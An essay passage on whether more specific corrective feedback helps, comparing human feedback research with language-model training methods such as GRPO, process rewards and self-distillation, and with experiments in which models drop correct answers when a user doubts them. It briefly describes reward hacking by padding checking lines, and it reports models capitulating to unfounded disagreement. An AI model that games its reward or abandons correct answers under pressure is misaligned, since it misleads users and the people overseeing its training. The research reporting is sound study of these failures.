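# When more specific corrective feedback makes trained models worse

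## What counts as feedback, as more specific, and as worse

Corrective feedback is information about what a learner got right or wrong, given to help the learner improve. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the early twentieth century. Developers now correct language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, much as a schoolteacher corrects students. They mark whole answers or single steps, write critiques and supply worked solutions. In both fields, more specific corrections sometimes fail to teach more, although people naturally expect them to.

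The best-known evidence on how feedback affects people is a 1996 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, by the organisational psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi. They found that feedback improved performance on average, but over a third of the measured effects were negative. They then looked for moderators, conditions that change the size or direction of an effect. Three of these may have counterparts in model training: whether feedback concerns the task or the self, how much information it contains, and when it arrives. It is hard to judge whether they matter there too without first defining "feedback", "specific" and "worse", because psychologists and engineers use these words differently.

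### Feedback to a person

Kluger and DeNisi studied what they called feedback interventions, in which an outside agent deliberately gives someone information about their performance on a task. One of their examples is typing. An instructor can tell a typist her average speed or tell her "you do not use your thumb", and both count. Her average speed summarizes the result but doesn't tell her what to change, while the remark about her thumb identifies one movement but not how fast she types. The definition excludes mistakes she notices herself, such as a misspelt word on the page, because nobody else gave her the information.

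A third remark, "you are the slowest in the class", is also loosely about typing, but it may well make her think about what sort of typist she is and whether the others have noticed how slow she is. Feedback produces self focus when it shifts attention from the task to what the result implies about the performer.

### How training corrects a model

A language model writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then samples one. Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing the next output. In reinforcement learning, the policy samples answers to a problem, a checker or another model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters (the numbers that determine its probabilities) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

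Much current training uses a version of this called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and converts each answer's reward into an advantage, the number that sets the direction and strength of the push on that answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Take four answers to one problem, of which only the first is right, and let the checker give 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Had two of the four been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. (These figures use the population standard deviation.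 Some implementations use the sample version, which gives +1.5 and −0.5 in the first case.)

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, describes the advantage as depending entirely on how one answer compares with the model's other answers to the same prompt. If all four answers are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so each advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens if all four are right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards the strength of the update is exactly the group's standard deviation, so an evenly split group produces the strongest update. The paper also calculates that, on a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, 44% of groups of eight would be entirely right or entirely wrong, and so would produce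 no update.

In this basic form, GRPO uses an outcome reward, a single score for the finished answer or task, so every token in the answer receives the same advantage. If a wrong solution has nine good lines and one bad one, training makes all ten less likely.

A process reward is a score for each intermediate step, or for each turn when the model calls tools and reads the results. The scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a second model that judges steps. In *DeepSeekMath*'s process version of GRPO, a PRM scores every step of every answer in the group, and the algorithm normalises those scores much as before. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

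Self-distillation trains a model, without a reward, to match the token predictions of a copy of itself that has extra information. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student copy gets only the question and writes an answer. The teacher copy gets the question and a reference solution ending in 14. It processes the student's answer without generating text of its own, and computes the probabilities it would have given to the next token at each position. The optimiser then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each position. The reference solution is privileged information, which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines as any signal available during training and absent at test time. Hindsight about the model's earlier failures would qualify, as would a hint written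 for the task.

It seems fair to treat the whole arrangement as a feedback intervention, even though a copy of the model may not be an outside agent in Kluger and DeNisi's sense. The copy supplies the predictions, but somebody outside the model supplied the solution that makes them worth matching.

### More specific in which way?

In her review of research on feedback to learners, Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, takes specificity to be the level of information in a feedback message, and she remarks that the literature itself is not very specific about it. The word covers at least two properties, which one wrong piece of algebra is enough to pull apart. The problem is to solve 5(x − 2) = 3x + 8, and a learner writes:

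1. 5x − 10 = 3x + 8
2. 2x − 10 = 8
3. 2x = 8 − 10 = −2
4. x = −1

The third line should have added 10 to both sides, giving 2x = 18 and x = 9. Here are five ways to correct it.

| Correction | Where it points | What it adds to right or wrong | Nearest signal in model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong." | The whole solution | Nothing | Outcome reward |
| "Step 3 is wrong." | One step | Nothing | Process reward |
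| "The answer is x = 9." | The whole solution | The answer | Reference answer given to a teacher copy |
| "In step 3 you subtracted 10. Add it to both sides, to cancel the −10." | One step | An explanation | Written critique |
| All four lines, done correctly | The whole solution | A worked solution | Reference solution given to a teacher copy |

The second column is localisation, which is how narrowly the feedback points to the part that was right or wrong. For models, the levels from broadest to narrowest are the whole task, the turn, the step and the single token. Machine-learning researchers call this the granularity of credit assignment, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of that field, sorts methods along a similar scale. The third column is elaboration, which is how much information a correction gives beyond right or wrong, such as the answer, a hint, an explanation or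 a worked solution.

Shute arranges types of feedback loosely along a single scale of complexity, from a bare verdict to detailed tutoring. The scale is useful for comparing classroom studies, but it hides how the second and third corrections differ. Neither is simply more specific than the other, because "Step 3 is wrong" locates the error but leaves the learner to fix it, while "The answer is x = 9" gives her the result but leaves her to find the error. Replacing an outcome reward with a process reward changes localisation but not elaboration, so classroom studies of longer explanations are poor evidence for predicting the results of such an experiment.

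Self-distillation mixes elaboration and localisation. The teacher copy receives a worked solution, which is rich in elaboration but doesn't identify where the student went wrong. The student receives a target at every token, which is the narrowest possible localisation, but none of the explanation. Suppose the student has written "2x = 8" and gives a probability of 0.6 to a minus sign as the next token, while the teacher, with the correct working in its prompt, gives it 0.1. In one variant that Zhao and colleagues describe, the advantage of a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. Here the advantage is about −1.8, which strongly discourages the minus sign at the point where the algebra went wrong, but the student gets no explanation about cancelling the −10.

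Scoring each line separately does not guarantee that each score affects only its own line, either. Suppose a PRM's normalised scores for the four lines above are +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and −0.5. Under the summing rule in *DeepSeekMath*, tokens in the third line get an advantage of −2.0, the sum of the last two scores. Tokens in the first line get the sum of all four, which is −1.0. Training therefore makes the first line less likely even though it is correct and the PRM marked it as correct, with a penalty half the size of the one for the line with the mistake. The rule makes sense because early steps can lead to later errors, but it means that "step-level feedback" can describe quite different treatments of the same step.

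Feedback can be specific and still be inaccurate. If the error is in step 3, "step 2 is wrong" is as localised as "step 3 is wrong", but it is false. A long explanation can contain several such errors. Accuracy also gets harder to define as feedback gets finer. The fourth line of the algebra follows correctly from the third but gives a wrong answer, so a sensible judge could mark it either way, whereas any judge would mark the final answer, "x = −1", wrong. A model usually judges the steps, while a simple comparison often checks the final answer, so an experiment that moves from coarse to fine feedback often moves to a less reliable judge too. If the finer feedback does badly, the cause may be the judge rather than the localisation.

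### Two ways to be worse

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of test problems before training and 60% after training on outcome rewards. A second copy, trained on process rewards, reaches 50%, and a third, trained by self-distillation, falls to 35%. People would describe both the second and the third as cases where finer feedback made the model worse, but only the third lost ability it had started with. The third copy shows absolute harm, which means performing worse than the same learner without the feedback or training. The second shows a shortfall, which means performing better than the untrained model but worse than a model trained on coarser feedback. A developer who finds a shortfall has wasted some effort and should go back to the coarser feedback, while one who finds absolute harm would have done better to leave the model alone.

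This distinction matters when comparing model experiments with Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 review of feedback to people. They measured effects as $d$, the difference between the feedback group and the control group in standard deviations. If people who received feedback average 70 on a test, people who received none average 75, and the standard deviation is 10, then $d$ is −0.5. Since the control group got no feedback, a negative $d$ is evidence of absolute harm. Model experiments often use a model trained on coarser feedback as the control, and doing worse than that control may be only a shortfall. If we counted those results as harm and compared their share with the over one-third of effects that were negative in people, fine feedback would look more harmful to models than the experiments show. Some studies of people also compare one kind of feedback with another, and the same caution applies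 to them.

Even absolute harm means slightly different things in the two fields. People in a control group usually still do the task, and they may get better through practice. Someone who improves a little with feedback, but would have improved more without it, therefore counts towards a negative $d$. An untrained model's parameters don't change, so a trained model that does worse than the untrained one has fallen below its own starting point, which is a stricter test of harm.

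Useful training experiments report both baselines. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, a study of a video-editing agent, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) used the same base model, training tasks and number of updates for every method. They scored both the untrained model and the model trained on outcomes alone, and their results include scores below each. They also used different judge models for process scores and outcome scores. This precaution addresses reward hacking, in which a policy raises the measured reward without doing the intended task better. For example, if a PRM rewards lines that look like careful checking, a policy can raise its process reward by writing more of them while the share of problems it solves stays flat or drops. A rising training reward is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved.

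### Updates, and feedback a model reads

People have to interpret feedback before it can affect what they do. The typist may accept her instructor's point about the thumb, or doubt that he knows how fast typists type, or she may not be listening. Shute notes that many learners ignore feedback that is too long or complicated. Rejecting or ignoring feedback protects people from some bad feedback, though they also miss some that would have helped. For example, a student who is sure of her second line can disregard a teacher who says that step 2 is wrong.

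A model cannot ignore a gradient update, the change to its parameters that an optimiser computes from the advantages or targets. If a PRM wrongly gives the second line a low score, the optimiser makes that line less likely, even if the model would have reliably defended it in conversation. The policy affects the update only through the answers it samples, because those are what the judge scores. When feedback has no effect, as when all four sampled answers are wrong, it is because the advantages are zero, not because the model rejected the feedback.

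Feedback in a model's context, the text available to it when it writes, lies between these cases. A developer can paste "step 3 is wrong" into the prompt and ask for another attempt. The model may then fix the step, repeat it, or dispute the correction. No parameters change, so the remark affects answers only while it remains in the context. Its wording can matter, whereas a reward of 0 is the same whether the judge was polite or scathing. If self focus has any counterpart in models, it is more likely to be found in how they respond to text in context.

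Self-distillation provides feedback both in context and through weight updates. The teacher copy of the model has the worked solution in its context and may use it well or badly. The optimiser then trains the student copy to match the teacher's predictions, which the student can't check because it never had the solution.

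## The finding that over a third of feedback effects were negative

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that feedback helps. In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), Kluger and DeNisi name Edward Thorndike as one of the two main sources of this belief. He supplied the theory, the law of effect. It treats telling people they are right as a reward that strengthens what they did, and telling them they are wrong as a punishment that weakens it, so both should improve performance. The law also implied that more specific feedback should work better. Thorndike knew in 1913 that school grades could impede learning, and he thought this was partly because they compared pupils with one another and partly because they were so unspecific.

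Some later data contradicted the claim about specificity. A few researchers argued instead that moderate specificity works best, but according to Kluger and DeNisi, that claim has no consistent support either.

The second person was Ammons, who reviewed fifty years of experiments in 1956 and concluded that knowing one's results increases both learning and motivation. One of his sources was Sidney Pressey's work on a mechanical device that showed students at once whether each multiple-choice answer was correct. Ammons repeated Pressey's conclusion that the device usually improved learning, but left out Pressey's report that it sometimes reduced learning, for example of Russian vocabulary. Other results that conflicted with Ammons's conclusion went back as far as 1906, but in 1988 Robert Pritchard and colleagues still called the benefit of feedback "one of the most accepted principles in psychology".

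### From 3,000 papers to 607 effects

In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi looked for results that earlier reviewers had passed over. They considered about 3,000 papers and could use 131. A usable paper needed a group that got feedback with no other treatment, a comparison group that got no feedback, and a measure of performance. An experiment that gave typists feedback together with a new speed target would not qualify, because nobody could tell which of the two had changed their typing.

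The 131 papers gave 607 effects, based on 12,652 participants and 23,663 observations. There are more observations than participants because many people contributed to several effects. If an experimenter gives feedback to 20 typists and none to another 20, then measures both speed and errors, the result is two effects and 80 observations from 40 people.

The average effect was $d = 0.41$. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who got feedback did better than about 66% of the people who did not. But over 38% of the effects were negative.

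People often restate this finding more strongly than the data allow. Even in the abstract of their 1996 paper, Kluger and DeNisi write that over a third of the *interventions* decreased performance, but they counted effects. A feedback programme that made typists faster but less accurate would contribute one positive effect and one negative. The 38% isn't a share of people, either. With a $d$ of −0.2, about 42% of those who got feedback would still beat the average of those who didn't. Any effect below zero also counts as negative, however small it is.

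Another problem is that 91 of the 607 effects came from one psychologist, Mario Mikulincer, who studied learned helplessness, the state in which people stop trying after failures they cannot control. Researchers in this field typically give people problems with no solution, tell them they have failed, and then test them on something else. Such experiments are meant to disrupt performance, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary feedback backfires. When Kluger and DeNisi left out those 91 effects, the negative share fell from 38% to 33%. (The rounded percentages imply that roughly two thirds of the 91 were negative.) After all their exclusions it was 32%. "About a third" is therefore a fairer figure than 38%, and it doesn't depend on one laboratory.

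### How much of it is chance?

Small experiments produce some negative results by bad luck. If the stronger typists happen to be in the control group, useful feedback can look harmful. Could luck explain why over a third of the effects were negative?

In an experiment with $N$ people split evenly between two groups, chance adds a variance of roughly $4/N$ to $d$. The 1996 data have about 39 observations per effect, which gives 0.10, and Kluger and DeNisi estimated 0.09. The observed effects had a variance of 0.97, more than ten times that estimate.

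A normal curve turns these variances into a share of negative effects:

$$P(d<0) = \Phi\left(\frac{0 - 0.41}{\sqrt{\text{variance}}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| What makes the effects differ | Variance | Share below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone, with a true effect of 0.41 everywhere | 0.09 | 9% |
| Everything, as observed | 0.97 | 34% |
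| Everything except chance | 0.88 | 33% |

If feedback always had the same true effect and experiments differed only by chance, about one effect in eleven would be negative. Removing chance variation from the observed spread lowers the share of negative effects by only about one percentage point. By the same calculation, most of the negative effects would not be trivially small, since about 26% of all true effects would be below −0.2.

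The calculation is approximate. It assumes that the effects follow a bell curve, but if they followed one exactly, the observed share would have been 34%, not 38%. A few very large positive effects would also inflate the variance and so raise the calculated share below zero, even though they are evidence that feedback helps. The calculation also treats all 607 effects as independent, although many came from the same people. The variation left after subtracting chance reflects flaws in the experiments, such as badly matched groups, as well as real differences in what feedback does. Even with these problems, the gap between 9% and a third is too wide for the negative results to be mostly noise, but the calculation is too rough for the difference between 33% and, say, 30% to mean much.

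### A theory about attention

Kluger and DeNisi proposed feedback intervention theory to explain the spread. The theory has five premises. To illustrate them, suppose a supervisor tells a typist that she types 40 words a minute.

1. People act on gaps between feedback and a standard. If the typist thinks she ought to reach 50, the gap of 10 gives her a reason to do something. She may try harder, but she may also lower her target, decide that the test was unfair, or give up on typing.
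2. Standards form a hierarchy. At the bottom are the details of the task, such as which finger strikes which key. Above them is the task as a whole, here typing the letter quickly. At the top are standards that concern the typist herself, such as being good at her job.
3. Attention is limited, and a gap affects behaviour only if the person attends to it. The typist may be falling short on finger position, speed and her standing in the office all at once, but she won't work on all three.
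4. Attention normally rests at a middle level of the hierarchy. Left alone, she thinks about getting the letter typed.
5. Feedback moves attention, and this is how it changes behaviour. "You do not use your thumb" moves it down to the details. "You are the slowest in the class" moves it up to the self.

Kluger and DeNisi expected feedback to work less well the further it moves attention from the task toward the self. Worrying about the self uses mental resources the task needs and stirs up feelings that may interfere. Their results broadly fit this. For example, feedback had weaker effects when it contained praise or when self-esteem was under threat. They advised combining feedback with goals people already have, which should keep attention on the task.

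The theory leaves out much of what someone would need to apply it to model training. In their later account, Kluger and DeNisi describe its main ideas as mostly about motivation and treat learning as beyond their scope. A gradient update changes a model's behavior without having to motivate it first, so most of what the theory explains has no obvious counterpart in training.

Kluger and DeNisi also admitted that a theory this broad risks being unfalsifiable. The meta-analysis had to use the wording of the feedback and the setting to infer where people's attention went. A theorist can therefore say that praise moved attention to the self when it fails to help, and that attention stayed on the task when it does help. A proper test would need to measure attention separately from performance.

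Some recent work uses the theory for interpretation without testing it. Zyberaj (2026), in *Examining the relationship between supervisory feedback characteristics and employee feedback processing*, states that the theory is background and not a model under test. *Paediatric oncologists' perspectives on Strategic solutions to develop Integrated Cancer Palliative Care* (2024) uses it to interpret doctors' views instead of a newer clinical version, because the newer version focuses on improving poor performance.

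### Which tasks suffer

Kluger and DeNisi tested the theory by looking for moderators. They coded each effect for features of the feedback, the task and the setting, then checked whether the effects varied with each feature. They compared the average effects with and without yes-or-no features, such as whether the task was physical, and for features that vary by degree, such as complexity, they compared effects towards the two ends of the scale.

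The task turned out to matter a good deal.

| Feature of the task | Average $d$ with the feature | Average $d$ without it |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Physical | −0.11 | 0.36 |
| Following rules | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Memory | 0.69 | 0.30 |

On complex tasks the average benefit is close to zero, but feedback may still have helped in some experiments and hurt in others. If effects on complex tasks vary as widely as effects overall, about 49% of them would be negative, compared with about 28% on simple tasks. Kluger and DeNisi attribute the difference to limited attention. Someone doing a hard task has little attention to spare for thoughts about herself, whereas on an easy task those thoughts may even motivate her. An audience has a similar effect, improving performance on easy tasks and worsening it on hard ones. They find it ironic that the people who probably need feedback most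 benefit least from it.

Physical tasks are the only row with a negative average, and the theory is less helpful in explaining them. Kluger and DeNisi concede that they have no theory that successfully distinguishes types of task, and that they do not know why feedback on tennis works differently from feedback on managing employees. They suggest that an intervention may improve one part of a performance while making another part worse. In a 1996 experiment by Kairi, people had to pick out which of three lights was furthest from the other two. When an experimenter sat beside them, they moved their hand to the target faster but took slightly longer to start moving, though the delay was not statistically significant. The experiment tested the effect of company rather than feedback, but a single overall score could hide a similar split in a feedback experiment.

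They also suggest that tasks relying on deliberate, rule-based thinking may suffer more than tasks relying on association, because they need more of the mental resources that self-focus uses up. The lower average for rule-following tasks would fit this explanation. They offer it only as a hypothesis, though, and the table cannot test it because nobody assigned the features at random. The memory experiments may also have used simpler tasks or a different sort of feedback, in which case part of the 0.69 would have nothing to do with memory.

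It would be rash to conclude that feedback will fail when models do complex tasks. The proposed cause of such failures is a limit on human attention, and the evidence for that cause is indirect even in people.

### Good news and bad news

In the full data, the effect of feedback seemed to depend on whether people were told they had done well or badly, but this difference did not hold after the exclusions. The helplessness experiments are a likely cause of the difference, since they relied on telling people they had failed.

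Kluger and DeNisi think that whether feedback is positive or negative has no simple effect because it sets off two kinds of reaction. If a typist's standard is 50 words a minute, scores of 40 and 60 are equally far from it. In the research they cite, larger gaps in either direction make people more aroused and more inclined to think about the task. But a score of 60 is also more pleasant to hear, and it leads to more thoughts about other things. These reactions could help on some tasks and hurt on others, then cancel out in an average over hundreds of experiments.

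A later experiment supports the idea that an average can hide opposite effects. CEBMa's *Rapid Evidence Assessment of the research literature on the effect of feedback* (2019), a review of evidence for managers, describes a randomised study by Van Dijk and Kluger. Compared with negative feedback, positive feedback raised motivation and performance among people doing tasks that call for creativity or similar qualities, but lowered both among people doing tasks that call for vigilance and attention to detail. If the study had pooled the two groups, it might well have found no difference between positive and negative feedback.

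### Has the negative share held up?

The largest later meta-analysis to count negative effects comes from education. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 994 effects from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. The average $d$ was 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative, about half the share in 1996.

Part of the difference probably comes from which studies the later review included. It covered only schools, colleges and similar settings, so it leaves out the workplaces and many of the laboratory tasks in the 1996 data. It also included studies with no control group, in which researchers test the same learners before and after feedback. If a class averages 60 in September and 70 in November, the measured effect of feedback in such a study is the whole 10-point gain, although two months of ordinary teaching must have contributed. About a quarter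 of the review's effects came from these studies and averaged 0.63. Effects from the controlled studies averaged 0.42, almost exactly the 1996 figure. The 17% covers both designs, and the share of negative effects in controlled studies alone would presumably be higher.

Some negative results may also be missing. Wisniewski and colleagues plotted the size of each effect against the size of the study. If journals published whatever researchers found, the effects from small studies should scatter evenly around the average. They scattered unevenly among journal articles, but there was no sign of this among dissertations, which universities accept whether or not the results are exciting. The dissertations also had a lower average effect, 0.36 compared with 0.49 for the journal articles. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that small or negative feedback effects seem less likely to be published.

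The most extreme effects came from an earlier meta-analysis of music as a reward for learning, which reported values of $d$ above 10. The original papers gave no standard deviations, so Wisniewski and colleagues could not work out where these values had come from. They removed 35 extreme effects in total, which lowered the average from 0.55 to 0.48. This can hardly have changed the negative share, which would rise only from 17% to about 18% even if all 35 were positive.

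The 2020 analysis by Wisniewski and colleagues reuses the educational part of Kluger and DeNisi's original data, which Kluger and DeNisi supplied. Half of its effects date from 1985 or earlier, and only 15% come from the last fifteen years it covered. The two meta-analyses are better seen as different selections from overlapping evidence than as an old result and a modern replication.

More recent reviews mostly give no new estimate of the share of negative effects. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 116 interventions that delivered feedback to learners digitally and found an average effect of 0.41, the same as in 1996. It also found that even simple feedback, such as telling learners whether they were right, beat no feedback. This is good evidence that feedback still helps on average when a computer delivers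 it, but an average of 0.41 can include many negative effects, as it did in 1996, or few. Zyberaj repeats the old figure of up to a third in a study of how employees perceive and accept feedback and whether they intend to act on it. Someone can accept feedback, intend to follow it and still perform no better. CEBMa also takes its average effect of feedback at work from the 1996 paper.

A common criticism of Kluger and DeNisi is that they combined too many kinds of feedback and task. *Following Up on Employee Surveys* (2021), a review of what organisations do with survey results, notes that the effects varied widely but so did the feedback and the tasks, which ranged from memory tests to physical exercises. This is a good reason not to apply "a third" to any particular kind of feedback. But results vary widely even within education. About 91% of the variance in the 1996 data was beyond what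 chance would produce, and Wisniewski and colleagues, who studied only education, put the equivalent figure at 86%. The two calculations differ in detail, so the comparison is loose. The claim that feedback effects vary far more than chance allows has therefore held up better than any single figure for how many are negative. In education the negative share looks closer to a sixth than a third, though there is some reason to think a sixth is too low. Reviewers still cite Kluger and DeNisi's figure for the broader mix of tasks they studied.

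### Six effects out of 607

The 1996 data contain almost no process feedback, and this matters more for the comparison with model training than any of these revisions. Kluger and DeNisi wanted to test whether feedback on the process, or how someone is doing the task, has a different effect from feedback on the outcome alone. They found only six effects that involved process feedback, about 1% of the total, so they dropped the moderator.

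They had little choice. Their effects varied so much that an average of six effects would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.8. Even if process feedback had averaged 0.41, the same as feedback in general, the data would have been compatible with anything from substantial harm to a benefit three times as large.

The best-known evidence that feedback can make people worse comes almost entirely from experiments in which people weren't told what was wrong with the way they were working. Some experimenters gave them the correct answer, and others told them how their performance had changed since earlier attempts. A typist in these experiments would have learned her speed, or perhaps how it compared with last week's, but almost never that she wasn't using her thumb. The finding that over a third of effects were negative is therefore no reason to expect step-by-step correction to harm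 a person or a model, but six effects are also too few to show that it doesn't.

Researchers have since studied process feedback more. Wisniewski and colleagues describe it as information about the strategies a learner uses, such as what she needs to do to understand and master the task. By 2024 Brummer and colleagues had enough data on process feedback to include it in a statistical model. Together with the other moderators that mattered, it explained the differences between their results. But a comment on a learner's strategy differs from a score on every line of her working. For example, "Check each step by substituting your answer back in" is process feedback that doesn't point to any particular line.

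## Feedback about the task and feedback about the self

The 1996 data are more useful on self focus, the shift of attention from the task to what a result implies about the performer. Praise can cause this shift too. "You're a born typist" is positive feedback, but it is about the typist, whereas "You typed 40 words a minute, ten short of the target" is negative feedback about the typing. Under feedback intervention theory, the compliment may well be riskier because it draws the typist's attention away from the letter she is typing and toward herself.

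Kluger and DeNisi relate this to an older distinction between task involvement, where a learner asks how she can improve, and ego involvement, where she asks how well she is doing compared with others. They say that both praise and destructive criticism are likely to direct attention to the self.

| Feature of the feedback or setting | Average $d$ with the feature | Average $d$ without it |
|---|---|---|
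| Praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| High threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 (low threat) |
| Discouraging message | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Spoken feedback | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Feedback from a computer | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Only discouraging messages had a negative average effect. Feedback with praise helped slightly on average, but much less than feedback without it. If effects with praise vary as widely as effects overall, about 46% of them would be negative, compared with 36% without praise.

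The last two rows are weaker evidence. A supervisor who speaks to a typist may make her wonder what he thinks of her, and a number on a screen is probably less likely to. But computers may also have delivered feedback sooner or on different tasks, and the difference in the computer row was only marginally significant.

Kluger and DeNisi only inferred that attention had moved to the self, and other explanations fit the same results. A typist who hears that she is doing very well at 45 words a minute may conclude that 45 is enough and stop trying for 50. A discouraged typist may decide that 50 is out of reach. Both would then type more slowly than they could have, even if neither was distracted by thoughts about herself.

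### What would have to be true of a model

Applying the idea to models requires three assumptions. The first is that the learner has goals about itself, such as being competent or looking competent. The second is that the wrong kind of feedback activates those goals. The third is that the activated goals compete with the task for limited attention, which lowers performance.

It is hard to tell whether the first premise holds for a language model. Developers train chatbots to have a particular character, and the chatbots will describe that character when asked. A tendency to say "I am careful" is not obviously a goal that a rude remark could threaten, but we can assume it is for the sake of argument.

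The second premise still fails for a reward update. The optimiser receives a number, and GRPO removes most of what might correspond to praise from that number. In the earlier group of four answers, the one right answer had an advantage of +1.73. If an encouraging judge adds a point to every answer, the scores become 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantage is still +1.73. If the judge gives the extra point only to the right answer, the scores become 2, 0, 0 and 0. The advantage is again +1.73, because the right answer's distance from the mean and the standard deviation it is divided by both double.

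GRPO also compares each answer with the others in its group, and one of Thorndike's complaints about school grades was that they compared pupils with one another. But GRPO uses the comparison to update the model's parameters, and the prompt for the next answer contains no record of how earlier answers ranked.

A reward can teach the wrong thing, but not by upsetting the learner or occupying its attention during the next attempt. The two remaining places to look for a counterpart to self focus are feedback that a model reads in its context and narrow training that changes how the model behaves in general.

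### Challenging the model without correcting the step

"Are you sure?" gives no information about how to solve an algebra problem. It casts doubt on the answer and perhaps on whoever gave it, so it is about as close as a common prompt gets to feedback that isn't about the task.

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), an early large test, ran 67,640 short conversations with ten models on seven classification tasks, such as recognising logical fallacies. A model answered, a simulated user challenged it without giving a reason, and the model confirmed or changed its answer. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. Laban and colleagues point out that people taking tests, by contrast, usually gain from changing answers after careful reflection.

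The wording strongly affected the size of the drop. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered scores by 7 points and "Are you sure?" by 8. Adding plain disagreement, as in "I don't think so, are you sure?", lowered them by 23, as did an appeal to a teacher who had called the answer wrong. A user's claim to have a PhD in linguistics lowered them by 18.

Newer models have shown the same weakness. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" or, separately, "You are wrong!" These are the numbers of correct answers out of 200.

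| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 correct answers when told it was wrong but only 9 when asked whether it was sure. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning 30 when told it was wrong and 72 when asked whether it was sure. If something like a threat to the self caused these failures, the blunter remark should have made both models abandon more answers, but GPT-5.2 abandoned far fewer after it.

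Different models seem to have learned different responses to particular phrases. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) also found that a bare expression of doubt made a small Qwen model abandon correct answers more often than an emotional appeal did, while the reverse was true for a small Llama model.

### Why accuracy falls

A model may also change its answer simply because someone asks twice. Neither Laban and colleagues nor Saadat and Nemzer included a condition that would show how often this happens, but Tang and Lin (2026) included one in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*. They used yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. A model answered once, then reconsidered that answer under three separate prompts. One was only a request to reconsider. Another added that a second assistant had given the opposite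 answer, without giving a reason, and the last also described that assistant as a specialist in the field.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from the rates at which each model reversed its right and wrong answers.

| Model | Asked to reconsider | Another assistant disagreed | A specialist disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4 | −16 | −16 |
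| GPT-5.6-terra | −1 | −4 | −9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two newer models, in the lower rows, answered a smaller set of 250 questions under slightly different prompts, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. In most cases, most of the loss comes from the disagreement and little from asking again. Claude Opus 4.8's score hardly changed, which suggests that the weakness isn't a fixed property of language models.

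Tang and Lin also give a rule for when reconsidering pays. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $h$ the rate at which the model reverses right answers, and $b$ the rate at which it reverses wrong ones. When there are only two possible answers, accuracy rises only if

$$\frac{b}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, then reverses 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, it loses nine right answers and gains five. Its accuracy falls even though it is five times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, because it started with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. To improve on 90% accuracy, it would have to be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one.

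Given this arithmetic, self focus isn't needed to explain why a model loses accuracy under challenge. The model can do so by treating disagreement as evidence that it is wrong and giving that evidence too much weight. Other results from the same experiments support this. When the description of the specialist ended with "but they may be wrong", Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 1.4% of its answers instead of 7.8%. A stated record of correct answers raised the reversal rate for all five models tested, though the increase was statistically significant for only two. Both changes are in the direction that weighing the evidence would justify, even if their sizes are wrong.

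*Who Flips?* (2026) reports that a counterargument can become more persuasive when the prompt presents it as the model's own earlier reasoning. This manipulation involves the self more directly, but it also seems to work through trust. A model that trusts its own reasoning more than a stranger's would behave this way without any concern for its standing.

### Is attention the limit?

The third premise, about limited attention, has some indirect support. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy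 rose by 5.7 points.

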